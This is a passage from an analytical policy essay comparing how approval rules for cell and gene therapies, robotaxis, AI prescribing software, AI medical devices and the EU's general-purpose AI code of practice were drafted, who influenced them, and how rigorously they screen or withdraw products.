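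Adnkronos' *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell Treatments* (2026) reports that 75 patients are to be treated with ReHeart and 35 with Amchepry. HeartSheet's history suggests that 75 may be too few to show whether ReHeart works. Terumo calculated that its HeartSheet study needed 49 patients per group to detect an increase from 75% to 95% in the share who avoided a heart-related death for two years. To detect an increase from 75% to 85%, a simple comparison would need more than 300 per group. A ReHeart study could therefore miss a worthwhile benefit, and the ministry would then have to choose between ending sales of a useful product and accepting weaker proof.

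Japan has begun to respond through its public insurance system. According to headlines in Pharma Japan, Chuikyo, the council that advises on what public insurance pays, called for a rethink in August 2024, soon after HeartSheet and Collategene failed. In November 2025 it backed halving the profit allowance in the prices of conditionally approved products. FIRM warned that the change could discourage research. The cut gives companies more reason to finish their studies, because selling an unproven product earns less, but it doesn't change the standard for conditional approval.

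### What Congress changed in the American bill

In March 2016 Senator Mark Kirk and colleagues introduced the REGROW Act, which would have brought a similar system to the United States. The bill would have let the FDA approve some cell therapies for five years on preliminary evidence, without the large phase 3 trial. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, campaigned for it. The International Society for Stem Cell Research opposed it, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the sector's main trade association, did not support it.

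In December 2016 Congress passed a different provision, in the 21st Century Cures Act. It dropped the conditional approval and created the regenerative medicine advanced therapy (RMAT) designation. A product qualifies if it treats a serious condition and early clinical evidence suggests it could meet an unmet need. Its developer gets earlier and more frequent meetings with FDA staff, including discussions about which surrogate endpoints might support accelerated approval. The developer can also use patient registries and medical records for some of the studies required after approval. The product must still meet the same legal standard as other biological medicines.

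The association's position does not fit well with the simple account that companies want the weakest rule they can get. Many of its members were already running expensive trials. They had reason to fear that a weak approval would make doctors and insurers distrust the whole field, as the theory of buyers' trust predicts. They also had reason to dislike a law that would let less careful competitors reach the market without such trials. Some of these competitors were close to the clinics already selling unproven stem cell treatments. Either motive would have led to the same position.

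The designation helps a company get a decision sooner but does not predict what the decision will be. By September 2025 the FDA had granted about half of the nearly 370 requests it had received. Only 13 designated products had reached the market by June 2025, but most of the rest were still in trials, so the small number doesn't by itself show that the FDA was strict.

### Elevidys: one trial and three decisions

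The approval of Elevidys shows how much room the ordinary American standard leaves for judgement. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys the muscles of boys who cannot make the protein dystrophin. It uses a virus to deliver a gene for a shortened version of the protein. In June 2023 the FDA gave the manufacturer, Sarepta, accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could walk. The agency based its decision on evidence that treated muscles contained the short protein. FDA reviewers doubted that its presence predicted any benefit, since nobody knew how well it worked compared with the full version. Peter Marks, who headed the agency's centre for biological products, overruled them.

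The confirmatory trial gave 125 boys either Elevidys or a placebo. After a year, the treated boys had gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and the placebo group had gained 1.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. The treated boys did somewhat better on other measures, such as how quickly they stood up from the floor. Marks relied on these other measures when he overruled the reviewers again in June 2024. The FDA converted the approval to a regular one for patients aged four and over who could walk, and added accelerated approval for those who could not.

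In March and June 2025 Sarepta disclosed that two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment. A third patient died after receiving a different, experimental Sarepta therapy that used the same kind of virus. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused, then agreed three days later. Before the end of the month, the agency let shipments resume for patients who could walk. In November it removed the approval for patients who could not walk, added its most serious kind of warning, and required a further study.

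Regulators in other countries had the same trial result. Japan conditionally approved Elevidys in May 2025 for young children who could walk. In July, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing it because the trial had not shown an effect on movement. The three regulators reached different decisions from the same data, each under a legal standard that Sarepta and its partners had not written.

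HeartSheet and Elevidys both failed on the main measure of the study meant to confirm them, and both manufacturers pointed to better results on other measures. Japanese reviewers did not accept those results as a substitute, but Marks did. He had stronger data, because the Elevidys trial was randomised and the families and doctors did not know who had received the treatment. But a company that measures many things will often find some that look good, which is why a trial names its main measure in advance. If a regulator accepts other measures after the main one fails, a company has less to fear from the confirmatory trial.

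### Treatments for one patient

A treatment made for one child raises a harder problem because it can never be tested in a large trial. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with a liver disorder that affects about one person in 1.3 million and kills about half of patients in early infancy. Within six months, researchers had designed a gene editor for the baby's mutation and given two doses. The FDA took a week to allow the experiment, according to the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society's *FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies to Treat Rare Diseases*.

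In November 2025 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, Marks's successor, proposed a route to market for such treatments in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. The framework has five elements.

| What the developer should do | A product that should fail |
|---|---|
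| Identify a specific abnormality that clearly causes the disease | A drug for a condition that doctors define only by its symptoms |
| Aim the treatment at that abnormality or its direct effects | A drug that only eases discomfort |
| Know how the disease develops without treatment | A drug for a disease whose course nobody has recorded |
| Confirm that the treatment reached and changed its target | A gene editor that never enters the right cells |
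| Show that patients improve, or decline less than expected | A precise edit that leaves the patient no better |

Under the draft, the developer should provide one well-controlled study plus supporting evidence, and the first study in humans may count as that study. Patients' records from before treatment, or records of untreated patients, can replace a control group. The developer should explain why a randomised trial isn't feasible and show that the mutation is unique to the patients concerned.

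A handful of patients can be enough to show that a treatment works when the untreated disease is severe and predictable. If half of all babies with a disorder die in infancy and five treated babies all survive, luck alone would produce that result about 3% of the time, compared with 59% if nine in ten babies survived without treatment. Treated babies must also be compared with untreated babies who reached the same age. A baby who receives a custom treatment at six months has already survived the most dangerous period, so a comparison with all newborns would make a useless treatment look effective.

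### The dispute over the standard

Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said at the launch that the agency's standards had not changed (Al-Faruque, *FDA proposes plausible mechanism pathway for ultra-rare disease therapies*, 2026). Makary told the same press conference that earlier standards for rare diseases had been "so high they're just not practical". Both statements could be true only if the standard had always been flexible enough to allow these approvals. The law gives some support to this, because it requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness without fixing a number of patients. The FDA was also moving towards one trial as the default for all drugs (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026), so accepting a single study for these therapies is not special treatment.

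Critics worry more about how widely the FDA will apply the framework. In their comment *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (Penn LDI, 2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support it for mutations that affect one or a few people, but point out that the draft's narrow scope conflicts with what officials have said. The journal article offered the route for some common diseases, and Høeg said the FDA would not limit it to ultra-rare ones. Lynch cites Sarepta's four Duchenne drugs, including Elevidys, as treatments that have a plausible mechanism but have shown no clinical benefit in trials.

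The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment to FDA on the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) objects that the draft never defines how small a group of patients must be. It also calls one provision an enormous loophole. Once the FDA has approved a gene editor for some mutations, the provision would let a developer add versions for other mutations in the same gene without treating anyone who has them. The developer would instead supply laboratory data showing that the new version makes the right edit and few wrong ones.

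That provision has a good purpose, because a disease with 100 mutations would otherwise need 100 trials, but it is also the draft's weakest point as a safety rule. A version that works in a dish but does little for patients with a particular mutation could reach the market despite the fifth element, improvement in patients. Laboratory tests would still exclude a version that often cut the wrong stretch of DNA.

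Developers' duties after approval are loosely worded. The FDA "will likely" require or agree on further safety studies, and it may require data on effectiveness if there are signs that the benefit fades. For accelerated approvals, it generally intends to use its 2022 power to require that the confirmatory trial start early. The earlier journal article went further and said developers would have to check that the benefit lasted, look for unintended edits and follow children's development.

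### Whether agency authorship made it stricter

Høeg said that staff of the FDA's drug and biologics centres wrote the draft. No committee of companies supplied a text, although the guidance drew on a public workshop in November 2025. The staff seem to have narrowed the scope, since their draft leaves out the common diseases that the FDA's leaders had offered to include and keeps the existing legal standard for approval.

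On other points the agency asked for less than developers had proposed. Timothy Yu, a physician who makes such treatments, and co-authors including Fyodor Urnov, who worked on KJ's, wrote that companies should be required to submit manufacturing data and results to a shared database. The draft only encourages data sharing. Urnov also co-founded Aurora Therapeutics, which plans to treat several mutations of one disease as a group. An investor put $16 million into Aurora, citing the FDA framework among its reasons, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments*. The database proposal would have made the rule stricter, though it may have been self-interested, since a developer with many related products gains more than most from pooled data.

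When an agency writes the rules, their strictness also depends on who runs the agency. Under Prasad, the FDA rejected or delayed at least eight drugs for rare diseases in a year, citing weak data, and companies complained that it had gone back on earlier advice. The agency announced Prasad's departure in March 2026, and a headline in BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* reads "Gene therapy makers rally after news of Prasad's exit". The companies' prospects had changed without any change to the text of a rule. Guidance is especially dependent on the agency's leadership because it binds neither the FDA nor companies. *FDA's Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* (Oyster, Weinman and Bushman, 2026) lists the framework among several policies that the agency first announced in journal articles, before the public had a draft to comment on.

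As of early December 2026, the FDA is not known to have finalised the February draft or approved a treatment under it. On 27 October it issued a further draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on applications and on managing products after approval, with comments due by 27 November. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) describes this draft as a framework for treatments that serve different groups of patients with the same disease. The agency is therefore developing the part of the framework that most worries the National Center for Health Research.

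### What ends an approval

| Route | Who wanted it | Who drafted it | What would end an approval | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's conditional approval | Scientists, companies and the government | Health ministry | The period runs out without proof that the product works | Two of the first four products gone by August 2024 |
| US RMAT designation | Companies, a think tank and senators | Congress | The same grounds as for other biological medicines | No separate route to withdrawal |
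| US accelerated approval, as used for Elevidys | AIDS activists, companies and the White House | FDA, with later changes by Congress | The FDA acts on a failed or neglected trial, or on a new danger | Elevidys lost one group of patients and kept the other |
| US plausible mechanism framework | FDA leaders, researchers and families | FDA staff | The same grounds as for other approvals | No known approvals |

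Japan requires the least evidence for initial approval but has the strictest rules for staying on the market, because its approvals expire and the company must persuade the regulator to let sales continue. In the United States, an approval lasts until the FDA acts against it, and officials who do so face opposition from the manufacturer and from patients who believe the treatment helps them. This difference may explain more about what happened with HeartSheet and Elevidys than who drafted either rule, although two products are too few to prove it.

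An expiry date on approval would be less useful for treatments made for very few people. If only a dozen people in the world have the disease, the follow-up study may be no more conclusive than the first one. Withdrawing approval also protects only people who have not yet been treated, because doctors cannot reverse a gene edit the way they can stop a course of pills. When a product treats each patient once and few patients remain to be treated, almost all the protection has to come from testing before approval.

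## AI products that need a permit: robotaxis, prescribing software and medical devices

A company can change or switch off software within hours. A government can therefore withdraw permission for an AI product that proves dangerous, so a weak entry test does less damage than it would for a gene therapy. Robotaxis, software that prescribes medicines and AI medical devices all need some kind of permission, and their makers helped to shape several of the rules.

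### Google and the first robotaxi laws

Before any state had a law about driverless cars, Google had driven its prototypes more than 100,000 miles in California with a person behind the wheel. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* describes driverless cars as almost certainly illegal at the time. Google worried that if a bad accident prompted the first law, legislators could set the technology back by years. In 2011 it hired the lobbyist David Goldwater, who had suggested starting in Nevada because its legislature tends to regulate lightly. The governor and other policymakers took test rides, and Nevada's bill passed before carmakers could influence it.

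Google may not have needed Nevada's driverless car law, since Calo (2011), in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, knew of no law that prohibited such cars. But a company planning a national business could hardly rely on the absence of a ban, because a police force or court might have interpreted existing law differently.

The law required Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write safety standards, and its staff had only months to write them. David Estrada, a Google lawyer, travelled to the drafting meetings. The department's head later credited his suggestions with making the rules far shorter and less onerous. Carmakers, insurers, universities and police also took part, according to Lake Tahoe News' *Nevada creates rules for self-driving vehicles* (2012). But the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recalled a session in which Google, rather than the DMV, responded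 to the carmakers' suggestions.

The finished rules required an applicant to have already driven at least 10,000 miles in autonomous mode. Google had driven ten times that distance, but a newcomer would have had to drive the miles somewhere else first. This fits the theory that a leading company seeks tests it has already passed, although there is no evidence that Google proposed the figure.

Google repeated the approach in California in 2012. Howard Posner, who analysed the bill for a legislative committee, argued that the state shouldn't authorise cars with nobody inside until the technology could handle it. The bill's sponsor, Alex Padilla, kept the provision and said that his office, not Google, made the decisions.

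California's DMV was at first stricter than the legislature. Its December 2015 draft would have required a licensed driver in every car and a demonstration test conducted by an independent organisation. Google said it was "gravely disappointed" by the driver requirement. The final 2018 rules dropped both requirements and relied on the manufacturer's own certification. Google's public complaint doesn't explain why the DMV also dropped the independent test, but dropping it removed the main check by someone other than the applicant.

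### What California requires now

California revised its rules in April 2026. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. Most companies must drive 50,000 autonomous miles at each testing stage. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to charge fares. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) took from 28 January to 14 August to approve one filing by Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project.

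The mileage requirement would catch few dangerous cars. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 13% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash, and an applicant doesn't need a crash-free record anyway. According to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, applicants must submit crash reports and data on hard braking and stranded vehicles, but the application requirements set no crash rate that would lead to refusal. State law leaves that decision to the DMV, which must be satisfied that the cars are safe.

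Much therefore depends on the company's safety case, a structured argument that starts with a claim such as "this car is safe enough for San Francisco's streets at night". The company divides that into smaller claims, for example that the car stops for pedestrians in dark clothing, and supports each with evidence from test tracks, simulations and public roads. It also states its assumptions, such as how often staff clean the sensors. A reviewer can then look for a missing hazard, a doubtful assumption or a test that doesn't support its claim. This approach suits products with too many possible failures for a regulator to list in advance, but its rigor depends on how carefully the reviewer checks the argument.

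The California DMV changed its draft rules after companies and others commented on them, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* lists several of the changes. The DMV deleted the words "completed" and "compliance with" from its definition of a safety case. Companies must also describe how their evidence supports the case but need not submit all of it. The DMV explained that a company keeps revising its safety case, that no single standard exists, and that the full evidence may be highly technical and long. These are fair reasons, but a reviewer who reads only a description can check the company's reasoning but not its data. The DMV may ask for more information and consult outside experts, so how strict the review is depends on how often it does so.

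Companies also no longer have to report every disengagement, or each time the automated driving switched off during testing. They now report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably. The old figure was a poor measure because a cautious test driver who intervened early made the car look worse. However, companies now have more say in what counts as a reportable event. The DMV rejected some objections. It kept driverless heavy trucks off most streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, though it dropped a requirement to list every route.

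California's entry rule is mostly procedural, though the DMV's decision could be rigorous if it examines the safety case closely. The industry was satisfied with the rules. The head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association calls them "a clear, workable path to test and deploy" in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

### What the crash studies show

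Waymo's cars have a good record on ordinary streets. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

Until June 2025, companies had to report much more minor crashes to the federal government than people report to the police. The researchers therefore read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

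Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes, compared with the benchmark's 58. For injuries of any severity, Waymo's result is almost identical to the institute's, but the underlying figures are very different.

| Crashes with any injury, per million miles | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
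|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars, all cities | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers, all cities | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% lower | 82% lower |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |

Waymo counts minor injuries that the institute's researchers would often have left out, which raises its own crash rate. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the roughly one third of injury crashes that people don't report. The same adjustment would lift the institute's San Francisco figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap between the two human rates is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars drive, while the institute averaged the whole urban area. Waymo's choice is reasonable, but the size of its advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on it. Even in the comparison least favourable to Waymo, which uses its own higher rate for its cars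 and the institute's lower rate for people, its cars have 55% fewer injury crashes.

The independent study is less informative about people outside the car. It found three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% lower than that of human drivers to nearly four times as high. Waymo's larger dataset contains 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from its benchmark, so the reassuring evidence on cyclists comes from the company. The independent study also found no deaths, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance. Of the 64 Waymos that crashed, 31 were empty, which reduces injuries regardless of how well the cars drive.

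Nobody can calculate crash rates for the other robotaxi companies, because only Waymo publishes its mileage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, therefore compared types of crash instead. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit far more often than it hit another car. Jang used a language model to classify the written reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck something, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. The companies write that text, and Jang concluded that the model's classifications reflected their framing.

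California's new rules require every company with a deployment permit to report its mileage each quarter. Researchers could then compare companies, and the DMV could set a maximum crash rate.

### Two permits that California withdrew or restricted

Neither comparison covers freeways, where Waymo has had several incidents. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026. In June it told federal regulators that its cars had driven into closed work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

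On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The agency wants proof that the cars can reliably detect work zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries. The company also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the order applied only in California.

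The Aeronautics Branch combined weak entry rules with strong suspension in the same way when it dealt with the Fokker airliners in 1931, but California acted before anyone died. An entry rule should catch a driving system that repeatedly drives onto closed roads, yet this one reached the public. The restriction was rigorous because it applied only to the dangerous use, and Waymo can't get it lifted by filing paperwork unless the DMV accepts weak proof.

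In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. This supports the idea that one accident can force a company out of the market. But the accident didn't close the market for everyone, since Waymo kept operating and later expanded. A careful company has less reason to seek strict rules for its rivals if it can survive their accidents.

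### Federal exemptions and the British standard

Most cars in the United States need no federal permit. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for features such as brakes and airbags, and no federal standard tests how well software drives. A company needs an exemption only if its design breaks an existing standard, such as by having no steering wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer if it finds them about as safe as ordinary ones. A 2026 House bill would raise that limit to 90,000.

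The SELF-DRIVE Act would also bar states from restricting automated vehicles whose manufacturer "has developed a safety case", according to Sidley's May 2026 description of the bill. If the final text required only that a safety case exist, and not that anyone outside the company accept it, the federal rule would be procedural and could replace California's review with one that tests less.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts with how safe the vehicles should be. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is stricter than the usual American comparison with average crash rates, which include crashes by people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. The Law Commissions, independent bodies that advise on law reform, designed the scheme after three rounds of consultation, and Wayve, a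 British developer, campaigned for the legislation.

Waymo's crash rate, 68% below the average driver's, would meet the British standard only if the rate for careful and competent drivers is at least about a third of the average. Nobody has a crash record for such drivers as a group, so officials will have to estimate their crash rate. The standard could be rigorous, since the government must authorise each type of vehicle, but it remains largely untested. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

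### Utah's agreements on prescribing

Utah grants waivers through "regulatory mitigation agreements", in which the state suspends specific rules for one company for a limited time and sets conditions in return. These rules reserve certain decisions, such as prescribing, for licensed professionals. The company and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy settle the terms without the public draft that precedes an ordinary rule.

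The first agreement on prescriptions, which Deseret News (2026) reported in January, lets Doctronic's software renew medicines for 12 months. It covers 191 drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed to the patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they go to the pharmacy. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%.

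Random sampling is good at finding common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose the software issues 10,000 renewals and makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000. It will make about ten serious mistakes, and a 10% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one.

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot. It wrote that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, and that going ahead without consulting the board might put citizens at risk. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the software must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician and that the state had no interest in any company's finances. Doctors may have commercial reasons to resist automated prescribing, but the board's complaint about consultation is sound. The board had the expertise the office most needed, and it objected three months after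 the pilot began.

Doctronic's best argument is that patients are harmed when they run out of medicine. Preventing that harm could justify accepting some errors, if the state compares patients in the pilot with similar people who renew their prescriptions the usual way.

### What the first 500 acne patients can prove

In October 2026 Utah went further and let software from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

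If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 cases in a row without a serious error is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so a higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the result. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so it falls to about 0.6% after 500 cases without a serious error.

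| Serious errors per 100 patients | Chance of none in the first 100 | Chance of none in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | Practically zero |
| 1 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% |

In the first stage, the physician can stop each bad prescription before the patient uses it, but this review would often fail to detect an error rate of 1%. The second stage measures the software better but protects patients less, because a review after the decision may come too late to prevent harm.

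These limits assume that the physician notices every serious error. If the physician catches only four in five, finding none in the first 100 cases is consistent with a rate as high as about 3.7%. A reviewer who has only the photographs and answers given to the software may not discover that a patient forgot to mention a pregnancy, which matters for some acne treatments. Reviewers may also agree too readily with a plausible recommendation. Following up with patients a few months later would catch some of the errors that both the software and the reviewer missed.

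Doctors make mistakes in treating acne too, and a pilot without a comparison group can't show whether the software makes more or fewer, even if its error rate is low. A limit of 0.6% may be good enough for a few creams, but for a drug that could kill a patient, it would allow up to six serious errors in every 1,000 prescriptions, and the state would need far more cases before loosening supervision.

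The pilot moves from one stage to the next according to the number of patients treated. Unless the agreement also sets an error rate that would stop the pilot, software that performed badly could advance to lighter supervision by treating enough people. The rule would then be procedural, despite the physician's checks. Those checks are also less independent if Nolla employs the physician.

### Medical devices and updates approved in advance

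A state can suspend only its own rules, so software that counts as a medical device still falls under federal law. By the end of 2024 the FDA had authorised about 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which analyse medical images. It cleared nearly all of them through a route that requires a new device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker usually shows this by comparing technical features and performance, often without a new clinical trial.

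*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 medical AI devices. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective tests, in which the software reads old scans whose diagnosis is already known. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which follows new patients. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) looked for published evidence on 521 devices and found none for about 43% of them. It found a randomised trial for only 22 devices.

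A company that has published no tests may still have run some, since the FDA sees confidential data. A retrospective test can also measure accuracy rigorously, and a device that missed half of all tumours should fail it. But the test can't show what happens when a tired radiologist relies on the software. A device could read scans well and still make care worse, for example if its false alarms led to unnecessary biopsies, and the FDA would often still authorize it by this route.

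Recalls offer some evidence on outcomes. Lee, Patel and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This difference may partly reflect the kinds of product and company involved, and many recalls are software corrections that leave the device in use.

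Makers of AI devices want to keep retraining them, but a significant change normally needs a new application. The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can release updates that follow it without applying again.

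A medical software company can draft the rule for future versions of its own product, which the FDA then accepts or rejects. Suppose software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays must find at least 90% of them in a test on 200 affected patients. A retrained version that finds only 87% on average would have about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the company tested ten such versions and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 73%.

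A good plan prevents this by limiting the number of attempts, keeping the test scans away from the developers and replacing them regularly. The FDA's guidance asks companies to keep training and test data separate. With a fixed pass mark and fresh data, a plan comes close to a rigorous rule, and patients get improvements sooner. The checking is weaker, because the company runs the test itself and the FDA may not see the results until a later inspection.

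### Whether the threat of refusal made companies accept strict terms

| Rule | Who wrote it | Entry test | Power to stop the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2012 | State DMV, with heavy help from Google | Procedural | State DMV |
| California, 2026 | State DMV, revised after comments | Mostly procedural | Strong, used against Waymo |
| Britain, 2024 Act | Law Commissions, then government and Parliament | Potentially rigorous | Strong, largely untested |
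| Utah's agreements | State office and each company | Physician checks, then procedural | State can end the agreement |
| FDA change plans | FDA and Congress set the framework, each company writes its plan | Rigorous if the pass mark and data are sound | FDA can act after release |

Heavy trucks are the clearest case of companies accepting stricter rules because they had been shut out of a market entirely. California banned driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds until April 2026, and now requires 500,000 test miles at each permit stage, ten times as many as for cars. Truck developers can drive much of that distance in other states. Some had already built up large fleets in Texas, so the requirement may be easy for them to meet and still keep newcomers out.

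Companies can operate elsewhere, which limits what any one state can demand. Google chose Nevada for its light regulation, and Arizona relies mainly on companies' liability for harm. In Harvard Law School's account of a debate on driverless cars, the mobility writer Andrew Miller argues for making liability the only rule, so that a company would certify its own safety and pay for every injury. This would give a rich company a strong reason to be careful. A start-up that could go bankrupt after one bad crash would have less to lose, and its victims might get nothing beyond its insurance.

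Miller also sees a danger that opponents of deployment could capture the rules. In Massachusetts, taxi and rideshare drivers were gathering signatures for a rule requiring a safety driver in every autonomous vehicle. The rule would block safe and dangerous robotaxis alike, so it would protect the drivers' jobs more reliably than it would protect pedestrians.

Robotaxi companies in California accepted regular mileage reports, a two-minute deadline for clearing emergency areas and limits on where a fleet may drive, which they might have fought if they could already sell everywhere. These rules mostly apply after a company has its permit. The changes that followed the comments reduced the evidence a company must submit to get one, and nobody set a crash rate above which an application would be refused. Companies may have preferred it that way, or the DMV may have lacked the data to choose a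 number. The quarterly reports will soon supply that data. If California still has no crash-rate limit after several years of reports from every deployed fleet, the companies' preference will be the more likely reason.

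## General-purpose AI: who wrote the first rules for products already on sale

Unlike robotaxis, most general-purpose AI models operate without a permit that a regulator could revoke. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without seeking any government's permission, and hundreds of millions of people were using such products before safety rules for the models behind them took effect. A developer in that position may still want something from the law, such as one national rule in place of many state rules, a safe harbour from lawsuits, or an easy way to show that it complies with a law it could not stop.

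The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply the most advanced models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce any "systemic risks", secure them and report serious incidents. It doesn't require approval before release. The Act leaves the practical detail to a voluntary code of practice. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

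### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code, so companies did not write it themselves. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) states that the experts had no financial interest in the outcome. They worked through four drafts between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

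*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, describes workshops with the drafters that only model developers could attend. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations took part in larger meetings, where they submitted questions beforehand and voted for the ones they wanted answered, but could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

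The Commission denied the charge. Its spokesperson told Kroet (*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*) that nobody had been favoured and that everyone could take part on equal terms, using "the same channels". But the Commission's notice accompanying the third draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), offered dedicated workshops to model developers, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The Commission had a reasonable case for the workshops, because only the developers knew how they tested their models, and defending them would have been easier than denying that they gave anyone an advantage.

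The imbalance may have grown towards the end of the drafting. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said in June that a few leading US companies had received exclusive access to the latest text. Members of the European Parliament later complained that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes to it.

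Access does not show what the companies gained. The drafts are better evidence, because the drafters published their reasons for many of the changes.

### Four drafts compared

| | First and second drafts (2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Required in the first; in the second, only if the developer lacked expertise or could not show that the model added no risk | Required unless the model is similar to, or safely derived from, one already assessed or on sale | Required unless the model is as safe as an earlier one or no qualified tester can be found |
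| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the second draft's main list of risks | Moved to a list for possible consideration | Not on the main list |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Keeping incident records | 12 months in the second | 36 months | Five years |
| Publishing safety reports | Required in the second, with redactions | Only where needed to assess or reduce risk | A summary, only where needed to assess or reduce risk |

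The code's rules on incident reporting became stricter with each draft, and its rule on outside testing regained most of what it had lost in the second draft. But the public got access to less information.

### The fear of a permit by another name

Outside testing worried developers most when it looked like a condition of release. The first draft, as quoted by The Decoder, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office (the Commission's unit for the Act) and others. Developers replied that there were few qualified testers. According to the drafters, developers also feared "a de facto pre-approval regime".

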